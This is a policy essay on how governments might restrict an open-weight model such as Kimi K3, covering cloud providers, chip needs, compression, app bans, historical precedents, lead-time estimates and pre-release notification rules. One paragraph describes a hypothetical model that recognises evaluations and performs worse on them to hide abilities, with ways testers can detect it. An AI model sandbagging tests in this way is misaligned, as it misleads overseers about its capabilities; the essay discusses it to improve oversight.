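Cloud companies are probably a more useful chokepoint for K3, because few people can run it themselves. Companies that sell access to K3 advertise it, so they know which model they are running. If an authority ordered them to stop, or to refuse certain requests, they could comply the same day, much as Anthropic did. Moonshot's licence also makes the biggest sellers easier to identify. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Lawfare reports that American politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

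Such an order would stop most ordinary users, including careless criminals who use a commercial service for convenience. It would not stop foreign sellers, and it would not easily stop a customer who rents bare machines and installs the model. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips, and the model was ready eleven minutes after launch. At a spare-capacity rate, the machines cost $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a successful ransomware gang.

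A cloud provider cannot easily tell which model a customer runs, but it can see how many chips the customer rents. An authority could require proof of identity for rentals large enough to run the listed model, which might deter people who do not want to leave a record. Legitimate customers would also have to prove their identity, and a gang could still use a front company or stolen credentials.

### How much Kimi K3's size helps

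K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). A computer still needs quick access to the whole model, because different tokens use different parts of it. On the discussion board of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a user who compared hardware concluded that the smallest practical Nvidia system for running K3 has eight B300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. The slightly older B200 has less memory, so running K3 takes 16 of them.

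Another user of Moonshot AI's page got the model running on 16 H200 chips, also an older type. A single request produced about 17 tokens a second, and 54 simultaneous requests produced about 147 in total. The report describes software failures and several repairs, so a buyer needs technical skill as well as money.

The government can restrict sales of such chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as undecided between strict enforcement of chip controls and a more transactional approach to China. Even strict enforcement would have a limited effect on K3, because it would not reach chips that customers already own, and Huawei's chips could run K3 on the day of its release. Chip controls also affect every large model and take effect slowly, so they suit long-term policy better than an emergency order about one model.

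Compression weakens the hardware barrier further by storing each weight less precisely, though this lowers quality somewhat. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* lists the versions below and measures quality by how often a compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's.

| Version | Size of file | Memory needed | Same next token as original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 594 GB | 610 GB | 79% |
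| Larger compressed version | 861 GB | 880 GB | 90% |
| Uncompressed | 1,560 GB | about 1,600 GB | 100% |

An answer can use a different word and still be right, so these percentages probably understate how useful the smaller versions are. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page by the maker of an even smaller version (330 GB), reports that this version solves 94.5% of a set of programming exercises, the same as the original. On a test of general knowledge, it scores 79.5%, compared with 85% for the original. These tests are short and fairly easy, and I expect errors to add up in a long task such as breaking into a network.

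Even the compressed versions are too large for a normal computer. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a hobbyist who linked four Apple desktops with 512 GB of memory each to run an 817 GB version. At Apple's 2025 launch price, the four would have cost nearly $40,000. K3's size probably keeps most casual users from running it at home, but it does much less to hold back companies, governments and organised criminals.

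Smaller models will erode even this protection. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card reached the performance of the best models within about a year. The true gap could be longer, because small models may do better on tests than in real work. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (lvwerra, 2026) describes two smaller models released in one month of summer 2026. One has 27 billion parameters, compressed to 3.9 GB, and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. It was downloaded 633,000 times. The other, Ornith-1.0-35B, achieved the best coding results of any open model of its size and was downloaded 1.14 million times.

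On these figures, neither is a substitute for K3. But the figures do mean that an authority should treat a very large model's size as a delay of perhaps a year, since next year's small models may not need a data centre to do what K3 does now. Newer large models are a more immediate problem for a listing that names K3. Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, about 100 days later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

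### Apps, businesses and individual users

Apple and Google can remove an app from their phone stores, and most phone users will never look for it elsewhere. But removing apps is a weak way to restrict a model. An app usually sends its requests to a remote server, so a reviewer cannot tell from the app alone which model answers them, and the developer can change the model later without updating the app. Reviewers can more easily judge the functions an app offers. App stores also have no control over websites or software that people install on ordinary computers.

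Businesses such as banks, hospitals and software companies have lawyers and auditors, so many would stop using a listed model before any inspection. This would shrink the model's legitimate market and give companies less reason to maintain tools for it. But most of these customers are harmless, and some use the model to find flaws in their own systems. An order that stops them but not attackers could make systems less secure, so it would need an exemption for defensive work.

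In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from making new sales in the United States from July and from providing software updates there from late September. Its software was already on many computers, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had good reason to replace it. A similar ban on a Chinese model could stop American companies from buying access or support from its developer, but the weights they had already downloaded would work as well as before.

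Finally, a legislature could make it a crime to use or possess a listed model. This would deter employees and hobbyists with something to lose, and let prosecutors charge suspects found with the model during other investigations. But police would rarely learn that someone had the model, because it can run offline and the user can encrypt the disk. Attackers abroad would face even less risk of prosecution.

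Possession laws make most sense when a model has hardly any lawful use. In February 2025 the British government announced an offence of possessing AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Police who find such a tool can infer what its owner wanted it for. They could infer almost nothing from a copy of K3, which people download to write code, translate documents or do research. A law against possessing K3 would make many of them criminals. A law against using any model to commit or prepare an attack would avoid this, although existing laws against hacking and fraud already cover much of the same conduct.

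### The European ban on nudification apps

A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July.

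Anyone had been able to download a capable image model since 2022, and Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. The EU prohibited products and uses instead of trying to recall those models. It added the prohibition to an Act that already allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. A company that sells fake nudes to Europeans now risks a large fine whichever model it uses, so it can't avoid the prohibition by switching to a slightly different one. The drug authorities needed several attempts to achieve anything similar for synthetic cannabinoids.

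The ban is days old, so the evidence on removals comes from earlier campaigns. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found dozens of nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores, and Apple removed more than two dozen after the group complained.

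These results are encouraging, but they are counts of sites and apps, not of victims, and some customers will have moved to another service. Both stores' rules prohibited the apps, yet they stayed available until an outside group complained, so a ban probably needs someone to keep searching for new apps.

Enforcement can still hurt this business. The operators want many paying customers, so they need advertising, payment services and a place in search results or an app store. Many of their customers would not know how to run an image model themselves. The ban on apps will hardly affect people who can run one at home, though separate laws against making or sharing the images may.

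### Encryption software and gun files

Governments have tried before to restrict software that was already public. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. At the time, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, but copies of PGP reached other countries within days of appearing on the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people abroad could scan to rebuild the program.

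The export rules had more effect on companies. Netscape gave foreign users a version of its web browser with 40-bit encryption keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student broke one message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using spare time on a network of computers. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could use PGP, but most people abroad used whatever came with their browser, so the rules weakened ordinary people's security for years. The government dropped most of the rules in January 2000. Many websites still supported the weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to break into supposedly secure connections.

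A listing of K3 could have the same lopsided effect, with legitimate companies giving up the model and attackers keeping it. But PGP ran on any home computer in 1991, whereas K3 needs equipment that most people have to rent. For a while, the government can therefore restrict K3's use through cloud companies, which it could never do with encryption.

Something similar happened with gun files. In May 2013 the Texan group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department demanded that the group take the plans down, and the group did. By then people had downloaded about 100,000 copies, and file-sharing sites continued to offer the plans.

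The dispute produced a rare exception to the rule on published software. Since 2020, section 734.7 has kept export controls on files that someone posts online in a form ready for a machine to produce a gun or its frame. The exception does not cover written instructions or drawings that a person would still have to convert. Congress or the Commerce Department could write a similar exception for weights above some level of dangerous capability. The distinction would fit quite well, since a machine can use weights directly but not a research paper. The gun exception has not removed the Liberator from the internet, and an exception for weights would likewise help mainly before publication, by giving the government grounds to require a licence.

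Regulators also turned to objects that someone has to ship. In 2022 the federal government extended gun rules to many kits for assembling untraceable weapons at home, requiring sellers to put serial numbers on the kits and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. A printed gun also needs ammunition, and its owner has to take it out in public, where the police can find it. An attacker who uses K3 against a foreign hospital, however, may need only rented servers.

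### Whether partial friction is worth having

A supporter of late listing can reasonably reply that most laws work imperfectly, and that imperfect measures such as locks and speed limits are still useful. If a listing makes a model more expensive and inconvenient to misuse, fewer people will misuse it.

How much a listing helps depends on whether the harm comes from many casual users or a few capable groups. Nudification apps do harm through large numbers of casual users, many of whom would give up if getting an app to work took an afternoon. If a listing deters nine-tenths of them, it probably prevents a large share of the harm. A listing offers less protection when a few capable groups cause most of the damage. Suppose that 20 groups want to use a model for a serious attack, and that a listing stops each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one gets through is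 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The listing is still worth something, because it stops 18 of the 20 groups on average. If each group would have attacked one hospital, the listing spares 18 hospitals, but if any one group could start a pandemic, it leaves most of the danger in place. A success rate of 0.9 is also optimistic for skilled groups, because they are best able to run the model themselves.

Friction can also give defenders time. If K3 finds security flaws in common software, delaying attackers by a few months lets defenders find and repair some of those flaws first, provided they keep their own access to the model. The delay shrinks if attackers can switch to another open model with the same ability, so an authority should test the alternatives before restricting K3, as it should with a hosted model.

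A ban would also reduce some benefits of open models, since those benefits depend on people who would obey it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", mainly because such models help competition and let businesses adapt them for specialised uses, but it says developers should reduce foreseeable risks. Casper and colleagues add that open weights let outside researchers study near-frontier models for safety problems.

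For a model like K3, the most defensible late listing would cover commercial services that offer the dangerous ability, exempt defenders and researchers, and not restrict private possession. It should lapse within months unless tests show that the model still gives attackers something they could not get from a smaller or newer one.

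## How much time there is between warning and open release

An authority cannot recall weights once thousands of people have them, so a listing has to be in force before the developer publishes the model. Supporters of emergency listing can argue that there will often be time for this. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in hosted models, because the companies with the best models mostly keep their weights private. An authority that tests those models learns what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. Unlike a drug agency facing a new street drug, it has warning and can use those months to write a rule.

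Events in 2026 partly support this argument. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and warned that this ability would soon spread. About five months later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Nathan Lambert judges to have reached the same level in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Five months is long enough to write a short emergency rule, but according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), policymakers in Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

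### Using the time to restrict or to prepare

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government on open-weight models. Its *Recommendations* call the time between an ability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open ones the "policymaking runway". NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best before an open model has the ability. It advised officials to list specific risks and to choose, for each one, indicators to watch, thresholds for action and possible responses. It did not think the evidence at the time justified restricting open weights.

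In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the same gap an "adaptation buffer" and would use it mainly for defence. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for new kinds of cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for measures that reduce harm from an ability that has already spread. Toner doubts that any government could permanently stop an ability from spreading, but she supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer. An emergency listing suits that purpose quite well because it is supposed to lapse.

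Defence still works if somebody publishes the weights anyway, but it is slow. In late October, more than six months after Anthropic's warning, Lambert described both a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people were calling "Black October" and reports that emergency security teams were struggling to keep up. Many of those disclosures came from people finding and fixing flaws, so defenders were using the time, but they were far from finished.

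### The usable window

Let L be the lead time, d the time an authority needs to detect and evaluate the ability, and n the time it needs to decide and bring a rule into force. The usable window is

W = L − (d + n)

W is the number of days from when the rule takes effect to when the first comparable open-weight model appears. It is negative if the weights are public first.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch. Finding out what else a model can do may take much longer. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months when *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported a new use of the model for attacks.

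The table therefore shows W in days for a test of 7 days and a test of 60 days. For each, it compares an order that takes effect the day testing ends (n = 0) with one that takes effect 30 days later, the notice period in the American drug statute (n = 30). A month is counted as 30 days.

| Lead time | 7-day test, same-day order | 7-day test, 30-day notice | 60-day test, same-day order | 60-day test, 30-day notice |
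|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 | −7 | −30 | −60 |
| 3 months | 83 | 53 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 months | 173 | 143 | 120 | 90 |
| 12 months | 353 | 323 | 300 | 270 |

With a lead time of six months or more, even the slow procedure leaves about three months to spare. With one month, only a fast test followed by a same-day order is quick enough. If the authority waited more than two years, as the DEA did with synthetic cannabinoids, it would act after open release in every row.

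The figures for 30 days' notice are probably too generous, because they treat L as fixed. A developer that has nearly finished an open-weight model could read the notice and publish before the rule takes effect. A same-day order avoids this, but it leaves no time for outsiders to point out mistakes, such as the weak evidence behind the June order against Fable 5.

### How long the lead time is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) made a similar comparison for Epoch AI for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. They combined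 many benchmarks into one score and counted an open model as caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR.

Two other measurements cover only cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's combined score.

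| Measurement | Date | Ability | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | General | 175 days |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

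Raschka's 64 days run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64 days are more useful to a drafter because an authority would have had that long to act before K3.1 Pro's release. For any ability that Fable 5.1 has and open models still lack, the lag is at least 93 days. Edwards and Emberson's average also includes time spent waiting for a better open model, so it is probably a little longer than the lag on the day of a typical open release.

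Their test for catching up is lenient, however. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. They also give two reasons the true gap may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

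Estimates of how far a single model lags can vary greatly with the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched a closed model released five months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind overall.

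It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's latest range is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Edwards and Emberson's four months is slightly longer than the three-month average Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. On its figures, closed models can now handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, and open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Trends like these rarely continue exactly, but a drafter should not assume that today's lead time will last for years.

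### General scores and dangerous skills

In July 2026 open models appeared to have nearly caught up with closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports scores of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5. (Fable 5's score is for the service as Anthropic sells it, which passes some requests to a weaker model.) Three points on an index are hard to convert into time. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, counting from GPT-5.5's release on April 23.

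The gap was much wider on hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American test, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. The tasks included writing working exploits, and K3 could not manage the hardest levels.

K3 did better at long, multi-step attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, gives results for a test of such attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this test. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 did so in July, which suggests a lead time of around half a year or less.

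An authority that relied on general scores in July might have listed K3 for hacking skills it did not yet have. It could also overlook a model with modest general scores and one dangerous speciality. It should therefore measure the lead time for the specific skill that concerns it, even though there are fewer tests of such skills. On Epoch's cybersecurity scores, GLM-5.3 (160) was still below Mythos Preview (165), though Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. If these scores are right, Lambert was a little early in judging that GLM-5.3 had caught up, and the lead time for Mythos Preview's full ability is longer than five months.

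### What can make the warning too short

All these measurements assume that a hosted model reaches a capability first, which is not guaranteed. At its launch, the open-weight model K3 took first place on an Artificial Analysis test of business automation. In a blind comparison of front-end coding, developers preferred it to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Neither skill is dangerous, but a dangerous one could also appear first in an open-weight model. L would then be only the delay, if any, between the model's launch and the release of its weights, which was 11 days for K3. A dangerous capability could also appear first in a specialised scientific model. NTIA points out that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, so a university might train and publish one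 before any large company had shown the same ability.

Distillation can shorten the lead time even when a hosted model comes first, because the release that serves as the authority's warning may also help competitors catch up. It is hard to say how large this effect is. Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days in total when K3 launched, so it probably contributed little to K3, although Moonshot could have learned from older models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much weaker at writing exploits than its general scores imply. That would make sense if hosted models refuse most requests for exploits, because competitors cannot train on answers they never receive. Safeguards against misuse may therefore lengthen the lead time for the skills that matter here. Selling a model only to vetted organisations,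 as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, should lengthen it further.

Falling training costs have a similar effect. Toner notes that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. NTIA gives the early example of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. As costs fall, more developers can reach a given level, and the fastest one willing to publish sets the lead time. Suppose each developer would take 12 months on average to publish a comparable model, with the same chance of doing so every month. The expected lead time is 12 months with one developer, four with three working independently, and two with six. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June,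 though most of them do not publish the weights of their best models.

Sometimes nobody notices an ability until the weights are public. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each, though Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A tester has to think of such a use before testing for it. If that happens seven months after the ability appears in a hosted model, d alone is longer than a six-month lead time. Toner adds that new techniques could make models already public much better at hacking. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore recommends that auditors get full access to a model before its release, so that they can retrain it and measure the worst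 it could do.

Models that recognise a test could also mislead an authority. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a model can tell when evaluators are testing it, which makes them doubt their results. If a hosted model performed worse whenever it recognised a test, the authority would discover the ability late and d would grow. If an open model did the same, the lead time would look longer than it was. Testers can look for signs of this by comparing test results with records of real use, or by retraining the model to draw out an ability it may be hiding.

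### Planning for an uncertain lead time

Raschka's figures include five well-known open-weight releases from 2024 to 2026, with lags of 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. An authority that tested for 60 days and then gave 30 days' notice would have been in time for only three of them. It would have been in time for all five if its order had taken effect the day testing ended, though for K3.1 Pro by only four days, or if it had tested for 7 days and still given 30 days' notice. These figures are based on general scores for a handful of models, so they are only a rough guide to the lead time for a dangerous skill.

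When L is uncertain, a drafter should assume about two months, close to the shortest of these lags, rather than the average of four. If a rule comes too early, it delays some developers, but the authority can fix that by letting it lapse, whereas a rule that comes after open release can do little. Lambert would probably consider this too cautious. He argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He has since become less sure that "fine" is the right word. If he is right about hacking, an authority can accept missing the window for some cyber skills and should save same-day orders for the worst cases. His argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

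The expiry date should instead assume a long lag. A rule that took effect on day 37 and lapsed after 90 days would end on day 127, three days before a model with DeepSeek-R1's lag of 130 days arrived. An initial term of six months would run to day 217, just past the seven months at the top of UK AISI's range. Six months is far longer than the two to four weeks that seem right for suspending a hosted model, but the burden is also lighter, because the rule affects only developers ready to publish a model with the named ability.

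The authority can also make d and n smaller before a warning comes. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with AI developers, government auditors inside the companies, agreed triggers for emergency plans, and drills. An auditor who sees a hosted model a month before it goes on sale can start testing before L begins. If officials have already drafted the order and settled who signs it, n can be close to zero. The authority should also start counting when the first outside customers get access, even if they are only a few partners, since most published measurements start at the public release.

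Preparation of this kind does not help when an ability first appears in an open-weight model. An authority can act before such a release only if the developer has to tell it about the model in advance.

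## Requiring notice before release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. British and American testers released their first results a week after the launch, so officials had a rough idea of how well K3 could hack about four days before anyone could download it. They had this time only because Moonshot chose a two-step release. DeepSeek had announced its R1 model and published the weights on the same day in January 2025. Even so, Moonshot published K3's weights a day ahead of schedule, as Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

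A rule that has to take effect before a release depends on someone reporting the release in advance, and usually only the developer can do that reliably. Chip sales and cloud contracts may show that a company is training a large model, but not whether or when it will publish the weights. *Pre-deployment notification* is a duty to tell an authority about a model before releasing it. Without this duty, officials may learn of a release at the same time as everyone else, though notification alone does not give them the power to stop it.

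The notice also has to leave time for both the tests and the rulemaking, which could take anything from a week to three months.

### Four existing schemes

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest duty to notify an authority. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. It requires developers to publish a report on each new model but does not require them to notify an official in advance.

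By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary review for new frontier models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models made by American companies are exempt, and that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. China's Announcement No. 48, of October 16, 2026, requires companies to register exports of certain technologies, including some AI models.

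| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US voluntary review | China, Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not public | Export of a technology on the draft list |
| Timing | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or knowing it will be reached | Before or at release | Before release | From October 16, including unfinished exports |
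| Recipient | European Commission | The public | Federal government | Ministry of Commerce |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Covered | American ones reportedly exempt | Covered, with easier licensing planned |
| Fixed standstill after notice | No | No | None announced | None announced |

### What should trigger the duty

Training compute is a popular trigger because a developer can predict it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it if they know the model's size and the amount of data. The usual approximation is

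C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each parameter, the computer needs about two operations to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that much data would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the Californian one. This estimate is rough because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its main training, adds to the total. Still, the largest open-weight model of its day may well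 have been below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Compute is a poor guide to the capabilities of specialised models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A drafter worried about small biological design tools could also set a lower threshold for them.

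Parameter count is easier to verify, since anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but it is less closely tied to ability. A small model with more or better training data can outperform a larger one. A developer can also choose a size just below the limit.

A ranking moves with the technology, so it does not go out of date as a fixed number does. But developers cannot be sure where a model will rank until other people have tested it. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came 13th in the world on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave models long tasks. 中财网's *月之暗面K3.1 Pro登顶多项基准 开源AI商业化加速* (2026) puts it fourth on a different index. A rule for the top ten would therefore cover K3.1 Pro only if it used the second index. Rank is also relative, so a model in 20th place next year could be more dangerous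 than today's leader.

Tested capability is closest to what an authority wants to know. If a model can write working exploits that earlier open models could not, its size hardly matters. But somebody has to run the tests first, and a developer might avoid running them if a bad result brought extra duties. It is probably best to combine a compute threshold with testing. Developers of models above a fairly low threshold, perhaps the European one, would send a short notice and run a standard set of tests. Only models that scored high on the tests for dangerous capabilities would need a full notice. Models built for biology would need their own, lower threshold.

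### When notice is due and what it contains

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once it reaches the compute threshold or knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power well ahead, so the notice should often arrive months before release. But the deadline isn't tied to release, so a developer that unexpectedly crossed the threshold at the end of training could release the model ten days later, notify the Commission four days after that, and argue that it had met the deadline.

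The notice can be very short. The Act requires the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and lets the developer argue that the model is still not a systemic risk. At this stage, it does not require a release date or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Companies that sign a separate, voluntary code of practice agree to submit a much fuller safety report by the time the model goes on the market. This report is useful for supervision, but for an open-weight model it may arrive on the day the weights become available to download.

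SB 53 has the same weakness, because a developer can publish its report at the moment of release. Its rule on internal use may give more useful warning. Every three months by default, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies often use a model internally before selling it, so officials could learn of a dangerous ability before the public does. However, a model could also be finished and released between two summaries.

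An emergency rule needs to require more than any of these schemes does. The notice should give the planned release date, state whether the weights will be public, and include the results of tests on a version without safeguards. The developer should also give government testers the model. To spread the work, the rule could require a brief notice when a large training run begins and a full one at least 30 days before the weights go online. Thirty days is enough for a 7-day test and about three weeks of deliberation, but not for a 60-day test, so the authority would have to prepare its tests in advance.

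### Who has to notify

The AI Act covers any company that puts a qualifying model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and its preamble counts a direct download as one way of doing so. Moonshot would have had to notify the Commission about K3 if K3 passed the threshold. SB 53 also covers open release, but a developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments. Its report need only cover basics such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company.

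That exemption protects small companies from paperwork, which makes sense for most rules. It makes less sense for model weights, because a downloaded model does the same harm regardless of its developer's revenue. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations already excludes nearly all small developers, since few can afford a run that large.

A drafter could also require websites that distribute weights to check for a notice before hosting a very large new model. A developer that forgot or refused to notify would then have more trouble publishing. The sites would need a simple trigger for the check, such as file size, and a developer could still use a foreign site. None of the four schemes has a fixed *standstill period* after notification, during which the developer may not release the model, so an authority that receives a worrying notice needs another power to delay the release.

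### China's Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in the American attempt to force a sale of TikTok. On October 16, 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26.

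The prohibited entries include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Large models that are less sensitive but still important would be restricted. Other AI entries cover particular abilities, such as generating malicious code and discovering software vulnerabilities, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

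The reported thresholds for large models are 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters and a place near the top of a performance ranking. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes the draft as targeting top-ranked models. But the ministry's explanation, as reported by Yicai Global, gives no numbers, so these figures are less certain than the rest of the scheme. It also matters whether a model has to meet one of the tests or all of them. K3.1 Pro passes the size test with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it may fail the compute test, and its result on the ranking test depends on which ranking is used.

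The treatment of hosted models is much clearer. A developer does not make a controlled export when foreign customers use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. A Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) agrees with Yicai Global on this. Installing a model on a customer's own machines abroad can be a controlled export. The American order against Fable 5 relied on roughly the opposite view. The Chinese approach better fits the practical difference between the two kinds of supply, because the developer can withdraw hosted access but not installed copies.

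The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, much as American export law does. This exclusion does not cover the first release of an open-weight model, because the model is not yet public when the company decides to publish it. The ministry proposes easier procedures for such releases, possibly including automatic licences.

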